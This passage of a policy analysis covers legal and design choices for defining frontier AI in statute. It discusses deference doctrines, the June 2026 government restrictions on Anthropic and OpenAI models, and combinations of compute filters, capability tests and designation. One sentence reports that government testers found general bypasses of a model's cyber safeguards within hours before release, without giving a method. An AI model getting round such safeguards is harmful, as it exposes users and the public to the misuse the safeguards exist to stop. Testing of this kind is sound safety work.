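*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted the statutory term "small electric motor" to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would choose the better of the two readings, unless it found that Congress had given the department authority to define the term.

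An AI statute could easily produce a similar dispute. If Congress had adopted SB 1047's equivalence clause, an agency might decide that 10^25 operations were enough in 2026 to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26. If the statute did not clearly authorise the agency to set such a number, a company could challenge the rule, and the court would owe the agency no deference.

Congress could avoid this problem by explicitly authorizing an agency to define "frontier model" and update the definition, which *Loper Bright* still allows. The authority must also cover the choice of measure, because an agency that could change only the compute threshold might have no power to use pretraining loss or a capability test instead, much as a higher MTOPS limit could not solve the problem of clusters.

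#### Major questions and delegation

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think the definition of frontier AI could qualify as such a matter in some contexts. An agency would probably face this objection if it used a general consumer protection law to decide which AI models companies may release. The objection would be much weaker if the agency were applying a statute written for frontier AI.

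Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide how it uses its power. Courts have usually applied this requirement leniently, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it in only two cases, both in 1935. *Legal Considerations* warned in 2024 that the Court might become stricter. But in June 2025, the Court kept the existing test when it upheld a telecommunications subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

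Under these doctrines, giving an agency broader power makes it easier to adapt to changes in AI but leaves more room for legal challenges. Congress could reasonably compromise by describing the harm and dangerous abilities itself and explicitly letting an agency choose and replace the measurements. The cases limit only federal agencies. The European Commission gets its powers from the AI Act, and California's agencies are governed by state law.

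Congress can rewrite any definition it enacts, but it has not yet enacted one for frontier AI. In November 2026, Representative Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Later that month, Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* still described the federal approach as largely voluntary.

### The June 2026 interventions

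The federal government acted much faster in June 2026, when it restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. News outlets then reported on June 25 that the White House had told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, apparently for similar reasons.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, two weeks after those reports. The government later allowed Anthropic's models back on the market too, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

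Two weeks is much less than the six months a fast agency rule may take, and officials did not need to show that either company's model exceeded a numerical threshold set years earlier. They could respond to abilities that appeared after training or only with certain tools. The delay also gave the government time to assess GPT-5.6. Before the public release, AISI found general ways around the model's cyber safeguards within hours, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. AISI might have found the flaws without the delay, so this is stronger evidence for testing before release than for the government's order.

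The government had no published standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. Agencies had until about August 1 to set up the classified tests that the June 2 executive order called for, and both interventions came before that deadline. Transformer reported that the White House had delayed GPT-5.6 partly to finish its testing framework. Although the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, Transformer called the result a licensing regime in practice.

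A third company with a new model that month could not have known how good at hacking the model had to be before officials would stop its release, or checked whether they were applying the same test to Anthropic and OpenAI. Personal relationships added to the uncertainty. Transformer, citing other news reports, wrote that the administration found Anthropic's chief executive "too difficult to talk to", and that President Trump's view of the company improved after the two men met. Without published criteria, outsiders had little evidence to rule out that personal relations decided the outcome, though these reports do not show that they did.

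The uncertainty also affected customers. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government over the restrictions on Anthropic's models, arguing that they threatened its existence. The NSA, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access to the model during the dispute.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer argued that the government was right to act even without defined standards. That argument is reasonable for an emergency decision, when officials believe a model may soon cause serious harm, but it is weaker once they have had time to write standards. Altman told the government that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

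Discretion can be more predictable than this. The European Commission can designate a single model too, but the AI Act lists the criteria it should consider, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A government could keep the details of a cyber test secret but publish what ability the test measures, which official decides and how long the decision can take. Companies would not know the exact score that would trigger a restriction, but they could plan for the process and challenge a decision that ignored it.

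### Combining a filter, a test and a power to designate

Compute thresholds, capability tests and case-by-case decisions fail in different circumstances, so a law can combine them. Models above a low compute threshold would require a short report and an initial test. Developers would have heavier duties only for models with dangerous abilities. Officials could also designate a model for these duties if it used too little compute to meet the threshold, or if it passed the test but later proved dangerous.

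In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed considering capabilities, risks and effects such as the number of commercial users, as well as compute, and setting thresholds that officials could update, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. SB 53, enacted three months later, did not adopt this combination.

#### Testing capacity

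A lower compute filter misses fewer dangerous models but gives testers more work. Suppose 60 new models a year exceed 10^25 FLOP, 240 exceed 10^24, and a full examination takes one team three weeks. A team can examine about 17 models a year, so the higher filter would require four teams and the lower one 14. If a one-day automated test could clear 200 of the 240 models, about four teams could handle the lower filter. The short test would have to be reliable, since a dangerous model that passed it would not get a full examination.

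The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

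The Institute for Security and Technology also questions whether the framework needs a new industry of private assessors. With only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent. That argument is strongest if the filter is high. If a lower filter brought in hundreds of models, private auditors or automated tests could screen them first, and government specialists could then examine the most capable ones.

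#### How much designation can do

The power to designate models matters most when the filter begins to miss efficient ones. Designation can correct occasional mistakes, but it cannot make up for a filter that has become far too high. Suppose the filter catches 90 of every 100 dangerous models, and the capability test identifies 81 of those 90. If officials later find and designate half of the remaining 19, the system covers about 90 in total. If better training methods cut the filter's catch to 50, and the test still identifies nine-tenths of those, 45 are covered. Designating half of the other 55 would bring the total to only about 72, even though officials would be designating almost three times as many models as before.

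Officials also need to know about a model before they can designate it. Frontier developers must report critical incidents under SB 53, but developers below the compute threshold do not. California also lets the public report incidents, and the EU's scientific panel can warn the Commission about a model. A law could require any developer to report certain serious incidents, however much compute it used. Small companies would then have this one limited duty without having to publish safety frameworks or pay for audits.

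Designation may come too late for an open-weight model, because people keep their copies after the developer stops offering it. Designating the model could still lead to restrictions on companies that host it and better safeguards in later releases. For open-weight models, a low filter and a test before release offer more protection than the power to designate them afterwards.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this design, but it does not require a government test before every release. It also would not cover narrow biological models unless lawmakers extended the designation power beyond general-purpose models.
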